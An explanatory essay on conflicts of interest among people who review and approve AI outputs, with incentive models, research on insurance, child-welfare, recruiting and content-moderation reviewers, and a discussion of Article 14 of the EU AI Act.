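# Conflicts of interest among the humans who review and approve AI outputs

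## What human review of AI outputs is for, and when a reviewer has a conflict of interest

In human review of AI outputs, a person called a reviewer approves, changes or rejects what an AI system produces, before or after the output takes effect. Insurers, hospitals, courts, lenders, social media companies and AI developers use human review, and lawmakers increasingly require it. A reviewer's decision to change or reject an output is called an override. Review is usually meant to catch the system's errors, but a reviewer's pay, workload, career or reputation can give them a reason to approve an output they have not checked or reject one that is sound.

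For example, a doctor at a health insurer might review 200 of the day's claims that an AI system has recommended denying as medically unnecessary. No denial goes out until she signs it. For each claim, she can open the patient's file and decide for herself, or simply sign. Each recommendation is right or wrong, and she approves or overrides it, so each review has one of four results.

| | Doctor approves the denial | Doctor overrides the denial |
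|---|---|---|
| Denial is right | Correct approval: the insurer refuses a claim it does not owe | Mistaken override: the insurer pays a claim it does not owe |
| Denial is wrong | Missed error: a patient goes without cover that the insurer owes | Caught error: the patient gets the cover |

Without review, all 200 denials would have gone out, so the doctor changes what happens to patients only when she overrides one. An override improves the outcome if it corrects an error, but makes it worse if it reverses a sound decision.

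The results are also a poor guide to whether she did any checking. If 190 of the 200 denials are right, she can sign the whole queue without opening a file and still be right 95% of the time. This is rubber-stamping, which means approving an output without doing the check that the approval is supposed to certify. The fault is in the procedure, so it is present in the 190 correct approvals as much as in the ten missed errors. The opposite fault is the reflexive veto, which means overriding an output for some reason other than its quality, such as a wish to show independence. A reflexive veto can also be correct by luck.

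### The argument for a human reviewer

Advocates of human review rarely set out their argument step by step, but it is roughly as follows. AI systems make some errors that would harm people. A person will usually stop such an error if they can see it, have the information to recognise it, have the authority to stop it and want to stop it. Organisations can put a person who meets these conditions between the system and its effects, so review reduces harm.

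The description of the reviewer matters most, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) turns it into a definition. The paper treats reducing risk as the main objective of oversight. Under its definition, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions.

One condition is causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. An override button does not give the reviewer this power if it sends the claim to an office where nobody reads it. Another condition is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to tell that something is wrong and how to fix it. The claims doctor needs the patient's file and the medical training to read it. A third is self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and follow through. A severely sleep-deprived person may lack it,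 and so may someone whose monitoring job is too dull for any normal person to stay focused. The last condition is fitting intentions. The reviewer must want to reduce the risk, give suitable weight to the interests of the people affected, and be willing to make the effort.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make a person morally responsible for the outcome. They consider oversight effective when the overseer has both this responsibility and fitting intentions. An organisation can give a rested, competent doctor the authority and files she needs, so that it would be fair to blame her for a missed error, and the review can still fail because she did not want to look for errors. Sterz and colleagues mention lack of motivation, "conflicting interests" and ill will among the ways intentions can go wrong. Their example of ill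 will is a racist overseer of university admissions who overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

Researchers have studied this condition less than the others. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that work on reviewers' interfaces has concentrated on helping people understand the system, and they call the design of the reviewer's job an overlooked dimension. In their workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, a little under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about other approaches, including concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, though there is no particular reason to think that the errors were in those.

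### Whether reviewers meet the conditions

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) presents the best-developed objection to the argument. It surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty of them restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen emphasize that officials may depart from the algorithm. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", without defining the word precisely.

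Green objects that all three approaches depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, which most of the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably. People defer to automated advice even after training and explicit instructions to verify it. When they override the advice, they tend to do so in the wrong cases. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which inflated detention rates. Explanations of the algorithm's output, a common remedy, sometimes led people to trust wrong recommendations more. Green also sees a structural problem in that an agency typically adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their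 own.

If that is right, requiring human oversight can do harm by reassuring the public about a faulty system and shifting blame from the officials who bought it to the employees who operate it. Green cites a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its human operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work.

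Green adds that where a law restricts only *solely* automated decisions, any nominal human involvement takes a decision outside the restriction, which gives the organisation a legal reason to want a rubber stamp. European data protection authorities warn in their guidance that if the human agrees with the algorithm too often, the decision should count as automated. But this gives the organisation a reason to want a certain number of overrides, whatever the quality of the outputs. In both situations the interest starts with the organisation and reaches the reviewer through the way the organisation designs the job.

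Green cites important earlier evidence on the other side. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to "screen in" for investigation. From August 2016 the workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from the home reached 18, the screen showed a "mandatory" screen-in, and a worker who wanted to drop the case needed a supervisor's approval. For some time a glitch fed wrong inputs into the model. The researchers could later calculate the correct scores and compare them with the ones the workers saw.

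The workers did not simply follow what was displayed. They screened in 66% of all cases shown as mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They did better with risks that the glitch had understated. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, against around 30% of the others. When investigators then visited the families, they opened a case ("accepted it for service") for more than half of the understated group and 15% of the rest, which suggests that the workers had picked up on real need.

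This is good evidence that reviewers can catch errors in real, high-stakes work, but it has limits. More than half of the wrongly labelled cases still went to investigation. Where the glitch had overstated the risk, workers showed little sign of noticing except at the very top of the scale. The errors were often mild, so some of the wrong labels will have been near misses. Because the glitch was unplanned and studied only afterwards, the study cannot isolate why the workers did well. De-Arteaga and colleagues point to the workers' continued access to the original records, the time they had to inspect them, and their experience of making the same decisions before the score existed.

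Those conditions do not hold everywhere, even within child welfare. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a case study of child welfare staff, 16 participants (80%) said they could not use algorithms as intended because of organisational constraints such as high caseloads and the resulting lack of time.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Green does not claim that review never works. The article proposes that an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it may use the algorithm, and Allegheny County could have offered some. Neither work establishes how much of the failure elsewhere comes from inability and how much from motive. A judge who detains a defendant against the algorithm's advice may be a poor forecaster, or may fear the headlines if the defendant commits a crime, and the override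 rate would be the same in either case.

### What a conflict of interest is

The most useful definition here comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who wrote about doctors' financial ties in 1993. He described a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is what the review is meant to serve, such as a correct diagnosis or a fair decision on a claim. A secondary interest is anything else the reviewer stands to gain or lose by the verdict or by the time spent on it, including pay, promotion and esteem.

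This definition describes a situation, so a person can have a conflict of interest without having done anything wrong. The secondary interest is usually respectable in itself, such as wanting a bonus or wanting to get home for dinner. The problem is that it may influence a decision it should not affect.

A reviewer's stake in saving time becomes a stake in approval wherever approving is faster than overriding. If the claims doctor loses part of her bonus for each denial she overturns, she has a direct stake in the verdict. If she has a throughput quota, meaning a required number of reviews per hour or day, her direct stake is only in speed, since approvals and overrides count equally toward the quota. But she can sign off in seconds, while an override requires her to read the file and probably write a justification, so the quota gives her a reason to approve.

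Organisations also create such stakes by means other than pay. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval for overrides but not for agreement, and workers still chose to override about a third of the time. Sterz and colleagues observe that reviewers who must file a report after each override may let an output stand if they expect to have no good explanation for changing it, although such accountability can also make people more careful. They also suggest that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs to feel needed. Other stakes come from holding two roles at once. A human resources manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them will sometimes be unable to do both well.

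### How it differs from other failures of review

A conflict of interest is only one of many possible causes of a missed error. If the reviewer would reach the same verdicts whatever she stood to gain or lose, given the same skill, information and powers, something else caused the error.

Lack of authority fails this test because paying a reviewer more does not give them the power to stop an output. Incompetence fails it too. A dermatologist who misjudges claims for spinal surgery will still misjudge them under a different bonus scheme, although a better scheme might persuade her to learn over some years. Fatigue is mostly a failure of self-control, as Sterz and colleagues use the term, since an exhausted person may want to check carefully and be unable to.

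Automation bias is harder to separate from a conflict of interest. It is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and it is supposed to differ from a conflict of interest because the reviewer need not gain anything by it. Yet organisations control some of the circumstances that affect the bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased people's reliance on automated advice, and other research in which social accountability reduced it. A quota may therefore cause harm through automation bias, when a hurried doctor relies on the recommendation without ever deciding to skip the check. Sterz and colleagues find the same difficulty in classifying "learned carelessness", the decline in care after a long run of good outputs, which they think could be a problem of self-control or of intentions. There may be no fact that settles whether a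 single missed error came from automation bias or a conflict of interest. Comparing many reviewers offers a better chance of telling the two apart, if some of them review the same outputs under different incentives.

Bribery passes the test, because a bribed reviewer would decide differently without the money. But bribery also involves a deliberate bargain, in which someone offers payment for a particular verdict and the reviewer accepts. A conflict of interest requires no offer and no awareness of wrongdoing. An ordinary pay plan can create one, and the reviewer may sincerely believe that it has no effect on her.

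Distinguishing a conflict of interest from incompetence or fatigue matters because the remedies differ. Training helps with incompetence and rest helps with fatigue, but neither gives more time to a doctor who has two minutes per claim.

### Hard cases

A doctor who reviews denials for an insurer has no quota, a fixed salary and a fixed time to go home. At the end of a long shift, she signs several denials that she would have questioned in the morning. She does this because she is tired, and she gains only a little ease from it. If the effort of checking counted as a conflict of interest, every reviewer would have one and the term would be useless. But if the insurer lets her leave as soon as the queue is empty, she has a conflict of interest as well as fatigue, because she can go home earlier by checking less.

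Whether a doctor who has a quota but still reads every file has a conflict of interest depends on the numbers. If a proper check takes six minutes and the quota is eight claims an hour, the checks take 48 minutes and the quota gives her no reason to rush. If the quota is 30 an hour, she can meet it only by cutting the checks short, so she has a conflict of interest even though she resists it. She may be missing her targets or working unpaid in the evenings. Using the same term for her as for a colleague who signs everything is a criticism of the process, not of either doctor. In her case, the process produces honest reviews only for as long as she is willing to accept those consequences.

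A reviewer can have a conflict of interest even when her interest favours the right answer. Suppose the insurer pays its doctors a bonus for every denial they overturn, and the AI system is so bad that nearly all of its denials are wrong. A doctor who chases the bonus will mostly make the right decision. She still has a conflict of interest, because the bonus would reward her equally for overturning a correct denial, and if the company improved the system, more of the denials she overturned would be correct ones. A bonus for verdicts that an independent panel later confirms would not create this conflict, to the extent that the panel is reliable, because it rewards the correct answer. Any incentive can be tested by asking which decision it would reward if the evidence in the file were different.

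### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of what the article calls "automation bias". For remote biometric identification, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

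Article 14 covers the first three conditions fairly well and the fourth, fitting intentions, hardly at all. Sterz and colleagues, who compared the conditions with the act, found little direct equivalent of fitting intentions and attributed this to the law's focus on actions over motives. They add that the act's heavy penalties do encourage compliance, but those penalties apply to the companies that provide and use the systems. Article 14 does not address how an organisation pays, times or promotes its reviewers. A company could give reviewers a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a working override button, but also set a target that leaves no time to use any of them. A court might decide that oversight under such a target is not "effective", as the article's opening paragraph requires, but it would have to base that decision on a single general word.

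No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems without changing the wording of Article 14. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards for how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had by then published one of these standards, on quality management,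 and were still working on the rest.

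## How private costs and rewards decide whether a reviewer checks and overrides

A reviewer decides whether to check each output and whether to override it. In a simple model, she makes both decisions by comparing what she stands to gain and lose. Most reviewers care about more than this, but leaving out their other motives at first shows what the incentives alone would produce. A sense of duty is easy to add afterwards.

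### Whether to check

Checking takes time. For a purely self-interested reviewer, the only benefit is avoiding a penalty, and she avoids one only if the output is wrong, the check finds the error, and someone would otherwise have traced it to her. So she checks if

q × d × t × F > k

where q is the AI system's error rate, d is the chance that a check finds an error that is there, t is the chance that someone traces a missed error to her, F is the penalty she then pays, and k is the cost of checking.

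Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a check finds 80% of errors, and a missed error has a 10% chance of costing the reviewer 500. The expected benefit of a check to her is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 500 = 0.80. (The amounts are invented and could be in any currency.) If the time a check takes is worth 1.00 to her, she does better to approve the output without checking it. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, the benefit would be 2.00 and she would do better to check. She breaks even at an error rate of 2.5%.

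If each missed error costs the public 5,000, the check she skipped was worth 0.02 × 0.8 × 5,000 = 80 and would have taken time worth 1.00. The public would want her to check at any error rate above 0.025%, a hundredth of the rate at which she starts checking. The rates differ because she expects to lose only 50 from an error that costs other people 5,000.

A more accurate AI gives a reviewer less reason to check, which can let more errors through. For example, a reviewer who checks 1,000 outputs with a 5% error rate might catch 40 of the 50 errors and miss ten. If the error rate falls to 2% and she stops checking, all 20 errors get through.

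That doubling depends on treating a check as all or nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) instead models checking as a search that can be long or short. In this model, a worker who takes the full loss from errors into account searches for less time as the AI improves, but the share of work that goes out with an error stays constant until the AI is too good to be worth checking. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and causes a loss of 600 minutes if it escapes. Checking is then worthwhile only if the error rate is above 0.85%. But if the worker bore just 60 of those minutes, the same formula would put the threshold at 10%, and up to a tenth of the work would go out with an error. Adjustable effort therefore removes the sudden jump in missed errors, but the worker's interest still differs from everyone else's.

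An organisation could raise the penalty as errors become rarer, but in the first example it would have to exceed 625 at a 2% error rate and 12,500 at 0.1%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) builds on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon to prove a similar general result about pay. If pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the amount needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. With a simple bonus for each correct answer, it grows at least in inverse proportion to the error rate. More elaborate schemes may slow the growth but cannot stop it. Penalties are also limited in practice, because an employer can rarely do worse to a reviewer than dismiss her.

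The chance of finding an error may also fall as the AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow*, a 2026 paper on supervising AI in high-loss work, points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets and concludes that the cost of verifying very accurate output can rise.

### Whether to override

Whether or not she checks, the reviewer has some idea of the chance, p, that an output is wrong. Suppose that approving a wrong output costs the public 900 and overriding a right one costs 100. The expected cost is 900p if she approves and 100(1 − p) if she overrides. The two are equal at p = 10%, so overriding is better for the public whenever p is higher than 10%.

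Her own costs may be different. Let A be what she loses by approving a wrong output, R what she loses by overriding a right one, h the time an override takes, and g anything she gains by overriding, whatever the quality of the output. She overrides if

p × A > (1 − p) × R + h − g

The left side is her expected loss from approving and the right side her expected loss from overriding. Collecting the terms in p gives her threshold:

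p > (R + h − g) / (A + R)

Suppose the reviewer bears only 90 of the 900 that a missed error costs, because few people would connect it to her, but all 100 of the cost of a mistaken override, because her name is on it. Writing up any override costs her another 20 in time. She will override only if she thinks the probability of an error is above (100 + 20) / (90 + 100), or 63%, so she will approve some outputs that she thinks are probably wrong.

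Now suppose each override also gains her 110 by making her look independent. Economists have studied this motive in models of reputation. The threshold falls to 10/190, about 5%, so she will override outputs that are 94% likely to be right.

More extreme payoffs make the evidence irrelevant. If the gain from looking independent reaches 120, the threshold is zero and she overrides everything. If there is no such gain and her penalty for a missed error is less than the 20 she loses by writing up an override, the threshold exceeds 100% and she rubber-stamps even outputs she knows are wrong. In either case, nothing in the file could change her verdict, so she has no reason to open it.

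Even a moderate cost of overriding discourages checking. In the first example, finding an error saved the reviewer an expected 50. If overriding then costs her 20, finding the error saves her only 30, and the error rate at which she starts to check rises from 2.5% to about 4.2%.

Rewarding overrides could bring the reviewer's threshold into line with the public's, but the organisation would have to get the amount almost exactly right and recalculate it whenever her other costs changed. Under the formula, a reward of 101 would match the two thresholds, but at 120 she would override everything.

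### Skill and willingness to object

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory separates sensitivity, or how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, or how readily the person reports an error on given evidence. In the model above, checking raises sensitivity because reading the file gives the reviewer more evidence, and the payoffs from overriding set the response bias. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, adds that weak motivation can impair people's ability to notice relevant cues. A bad incentive can therefore make reviewers less able to detect errors as well as less willing to report them.

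Each threshold determines how strong the evidence of an error must be. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the odds of an error before anyone opens the file are 1 to 49. The public's threshold of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, to reach that threshold, the evidence in the file must be about 5.4 times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a right one. The reviewer with a 63% threshold needs evidence that is 84 times as likely, and the one who wants to look independent needs evidence that is only 2.7 times as likely.

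The table compares three equally skilled reviewers who each read the same 1,000 files, 20 of which contain a wrong output. The strength of the evidence of error is assumed to follow a bell curve, with a mean two standard deviations higher for wrong outputs than for right ones.

| Reviewer's payoffs | Overrides above | Errors caught, of 20 | Right outputs overridden, of 980 | Cost of mistakes to the public |
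|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the public's | 10% | 11 | 32 | 11,100 |
| Bears 90 of the 900, plus 20 in time | 63% | 2 | 1 | 16,000 |
| The same, but gains 110 by overriding | 5% | 14 | 65 | 12,100 |

With no review, the mistakes would cost 18,000. If a reviewer caught only two of 20 errors, her manager might well send her on a training course, although she is as skilled as the others. The reviewer who catches the most errors is not the best, because her mistaken overrides cost more than the extra errors she catches would have. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, similarly argues that exams that score only the errors caught reward suspicion. It recommends including surprising but true statements and scoring whether people leave them alone.

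### Mistakes made against the AI's advice

The same mistake may have worse consequences for a reviewer if she made it against the AI's advice. When a released defendant commits a crime, the judge is likely to be in more trouble if an algorithm had recommended jail. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who shares the public's aims but bears an extra cost for mistakes made against the recommendation. With the public costs of 900 and 100 used above, an extra cost of 200 for overriding a correct output raises the override threshold from 10% to 300/1,200, or 25%.

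Unlike paperwork, this cost applies only to mistakes. A reviewer who is certain an output is wrong will still override it, so the distortion is greatest in doubtful cases. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that increasing this cost never benefits the public. They also show that in some settings giving any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none, because the decision-maker stops acting on knowledge that the algorithm lacks.

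McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two sources for the extra cost. One is institutional, such as audits of people who depart from the recommendation. The other is psychological, because people tend to feel losses more keenly than equal gains and may treat the recommendation as the baseline for measuring losses. The audits create a conflict of interest, while loss aversion is closer to automation bias. Both raise the threshold for overriding in the same way, but abolishing the audits would address only the first. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the algorithm withhold its least certain recommendations, which could help with both because the reviewer would then have nothing to depart from. Their argument is theoretical, though they cite a study of bail decisions in which recommendations changed how judges weighed risks.

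### An experiment with recruiters

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when they have a better AI. The 181 professional recruiters in the experiment each read 44 CVs for a software engineering job and decided whether each candidate was good enough at mathematics to interview. The CVs described real people who had taken a numeracy test in an international survey, so every decision had a right answer. The recruiters earned their normal hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

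Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters an AI that was right always, about 85% of the time or about 75% of the time, or no AI. Those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on the first 12 CVs, with feedback. The main analysis covers the other 32 CVs and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

Recruiters followed the 85% AI on about 74% of CVs and the 75% AI on about 53%. Those with no AI spent around 20 seconds on each CV, and those with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer. This fits the prediction that people check more when they expect more errors. But recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those working alone, so the experiment shows more clearly that a weaker AI increases effort than that a better one reduces it.

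The results for accuracy are less convincing. Recruiters working alone were right 72.3% of the time, compared with about 74.4% for those using the 85%-accurate AI and 75.4% for those using the 75%-accurate AI. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also took account of the recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

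Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% AI could have scored 85% by following it every time. Their overrides must have spoiled more good recommendations than they corrected bad ones, so they would have done better to defer more. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two systems differed in more than the accuracy figure. One had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some", so nobody can tell which difference mattered. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort, which seems fair. The bonus was the same for everyone, so the experiment cannot show how reviewers respond to a larger reward.

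*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found a similar mixture of too little effort and too little deference in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants made less effort when the AI was confident, yet they also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement rather than because they underrated the AI. In the model's terms, such people misjudge p, and may override correct outputs even if their payoffs exactly match the public's.

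### Duty, interest and misjudged error rates

Most reviewers have some conscience, and in the model even a little can be enough to make them check. Suppose the reviewer in the first example would feel guilty about missing an error, even if nobody traced it to her. At a 2% error rate, she would check if avoiding the guilt were worth just 12.5 to her, compared with the 5,000 that the error costs other people. But she would feel guilty only if there were an error to miss, so at an error rate of 0.1%, avoiding the guilt would have to be worth 1,200.

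As AI improves, a reviewer who feels a duty to the procedure is more likely to keep checking than one who cares only about results. A doctor who thinks it dishonest to sign a file she has not read has a reason to read it whether or not it contains an error. At a 2% error rate, the check is worthwhile if avoiding that dishonesty is worth at least 0.20 to her. Even with a perfect AI, it need only be worth 1.00, the full cost of the check.

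*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research for managers, warns that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. People also differ in how conscientious they are, and a better AI may change who volunteers. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models academic peer reviewers who can let AI do their work. Once the AI is good enough, less conscientious people who would have declined to review a paper accept and make no effort, so the number of reviewers rises while their average effort falls.

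Interest in the work can also offset the effort of checking. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said that how closely they checked depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. This is close to the model's assumptions. One interviewee described not checking as "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

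But the same researchers found failures that the model does not explain. They gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI coding agent, which sometimes introduced a defect that caused no visible failure. Participants often missed these defects yet felt highly confident. Some ran generic checks that produced no useful evidence, and others misread the evidence they had. These people had made some effort to check, and a stronger incentive might only have led them to run more of the same checks.

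Reviewers can also be wrong about how often the AI fails. If the true error rate is 5% but the reviewer in the first example believes it is 2%, she will skip a check that would have benefited even her. Knowing only that AI makes mistakes is too imprecise to prevent this. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Someone who thinks the error rate is 2% and someone who thinks it is 5% could both give that answer.

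Lijo tested how a mistaken belief about the error rate affects checking, but the reviewer was an AI model, so the result is only suggestive about people. The model checked AI-drafted briefs with nine figures each, and its instructions stated the costs of checking and of errors. When given the true error rate, it switched from checking nothing to checking everything close to the break-even point. When told that errors were one-tenth as common as they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

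A reviewer who believes the AI is reliable can stop checking its work and so miss the errors that would correct that belief. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed had examined the AI's work closely at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Establishing that an AI is reliable takes more evidence than most people would expect. By Lijo's calculation, a reviewer must thoroughly check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. After 30 clean drafts, a reviewer can rule out only error rates above about 10%.

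## Quotas and quality scores in content moderation and clinical alerts

Content moderators decide whether social media posts break a platform's rules. Their incentives are more explicit than those of most reviewers, because employers often give them both a throughput quota and a score for how well they judge. Time spent checking a post makes the quota harder to meet. The score is usually an agreement score, which counts how often a moderator's verdicts match those of an auditor, other reviewers or the AI, so disagreeing lowers it even when the moderator is right.

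### How a moderation queue works

Suppose a user posts, "I'll murder my neighbour if he plays the drums again." Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, outlines a typical process in which the platform has already written detailed guidelines and trained its moderators and automated classifiers to apply its policies. A classifier flags the word "murder" and suggests the label "violent threat". The post then goes into a queue for a human moderator.

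A moderator has perhaps 20 seconds to judge a post. She can leave it up, remove it or choose something in between, such as de-ranking it so that fewer people see it. In some queues she must submit a verdict before moving on, so she cannot set a hard case aside for later.

An auditor, often called a quality analyst, later rechecks a sample of a reviewer's verdicts. The reviewer's accuracy score is the share the auditor agrees with. *Engineered precarities* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for Germany's development agency, GIZ, reports that workers can receive warnings or lose their role based on measurements of their speed and accuracy. Some employers also use the scores to decide pay.

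### How an agreement score discourages correct overrides

The moderator thinks the post about the drums is a joke and would like to override the label. Her score depends on whether the auditor agrees with her decision. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that the label is wrong. The auditor upholds every correct label but, because he is also in a hurry, notices only 60% of the wrong ones. He will agree with an override 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time and with an approval 58% of the time. She can therefore expect a better score if she approves the label, even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

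In general, overriding improves her expected score only if

p × c > 1/2

where p is still the chance that the output is wrong, and c is the chance that the auditor notices when it is. If c is 60%, she must be more than 83% sure of the error before she overrides. If the auditor notices half of the wrong labels or fewer, even certainty is not enough. An employer that scores moderators against the AI's own labels has set c to zero. Scoring them against each other is not much safer, because each moderator then has a reason to guess what the rest will choose, and the suggested label is the obvious guess.

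In the model of the reviewer's private costs, a quota makes it more burdensome to check an output and to spend time overriding it. An agreement score can also penalize a moderator for overriding an output that was wrong, which the model did not include.

With only a quota, a moderator could approve every label without reading it. A quality score makes that risky if the auditor is careful. If the auditor caught every wrong label, a moderator would score best by choosing the verdict more likely to be right. The score would still count all mistakes equally, although leaving up a real threat can do far more harm than deleting a joke.

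Auditors are likely to be least reliable on the posts that most need a human. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held workshops with 33 practitioners from technology companies, universities and non-profit organisations. A data science manager at Twitter told her that the hardest cases go to human moderators because algorithms cannot detect them properly. Another participant said that in one of the largest datasets, about a third of annotators disagreed even about posts rated as toxic. When competent people disagree that often, an auditor's verdict is more like a second opinion than a correct answer.

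Approving a wrong label can also make the software worse. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022) explains that moderators' decisions supply training data for automated systems. A moderator who copies a wrong label to protect her score may therefore train the classifier to repeat the mistake.

### What moderators report

The table gives the targets that moderators and researchers have reported. The averages assume an eight-hour shift with no breaks.

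| Workplace | Target | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators in India | About 1,500 items a shift | 19 seconds |
| TikTok in London, initially | 1,000 videos a day | 29 seconds |
| TikTok in London, later | 172 videos an hour | 21 seconds |

The Indian figure comes from research by the University of Queensland and the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi. For *To let content be or not be*, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 moderators, and Chatterjee also watched moderators work over screen sharing. Queensland's summary of the research, *Judgement call* (2025), puts the time for each decision at 15 to 20 seconds. Moderators also had to be at least 95% accurate, which allows up to 75 mistakes in a shift of 1,500 items.

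The screen-sharing sessions produced the most specific evidence of what moderators do under such a target. On one platform, de-ranking a post took four steps, while removing a post or ending a live stream took two. A 28-year-old audio moderator said she "would never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time". She skipped the posts that needed it, so material such as impersonations often stayed fully visible until another moderator dealt with it. According to the University of Queensland, moderators on some platforms tended to remove such posts instead. The four-step procedure could therefore lead to too little or too much enforcement, depending on which shortcut was available.

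*Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) describes another moderator, who deleted the words her software highlighted as suspect without considering the context. This was rubber-stamping, but her supervisor had told her to make sure that none of the highlighted words remained. More time for each item would not have helped her much unless the supervisor had also changed that instruction.

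Over time, moderators also reduced long guidelines to a short personal list of clear violations that they could apply quickly. Such a list may work well for most of the queue but still fail on the ambiguous posts that platforms need people to judge.

The London figures come from *Unveiling* (2026), for which Gebrekidan interviewed 11 current and former TikTok workers as part of the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project about the people who moderate content and label data. Moderators had to watch every video to the end, usually at double speed. At 172 videos an hour, they had an average of about 21 seconds for each, so watching any video longer than about 42 seconds at double speed took more than the average time, before they had considered the rules. They had up to a minute to consult the guidelines, but anyone who used the full minute each time would finish fewer than 60 videos an hour.

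The same workers said they had to keep their accuracy score above 90% and that lower accuracy meant lower pay. When people disagreed about a post, a quality analyst decided who was right. A moderator who scored below 90% at least three times in a row went onto a performance improvement plan, which one former moderator called a way of letting people go. Moderators could dispute the results, but he found the process stressful and a waste of everyone's time. Bonuses were competitive, and he said a moderator might lose out to a colleague who did just 0.2% better.

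With margins that small, a moderator can disagree on principle only a few times. If ordinary mistakes already lower her score by seven percentage points, she can lose only three more before it reaches 90%, even if she was right about all three. However, none of the London workers described approving a label they believed to be wrong, so the effect on their verdicts is an inference from the scoring rules.

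*Behind the "For You"* (Lúcio, 2026), also written for the Data Workers' Inquiry, describes a similar system of relentless metrics and competition among colleagues. Its author, an anonymous moderator, has worked both for ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and for outsourcing firms.

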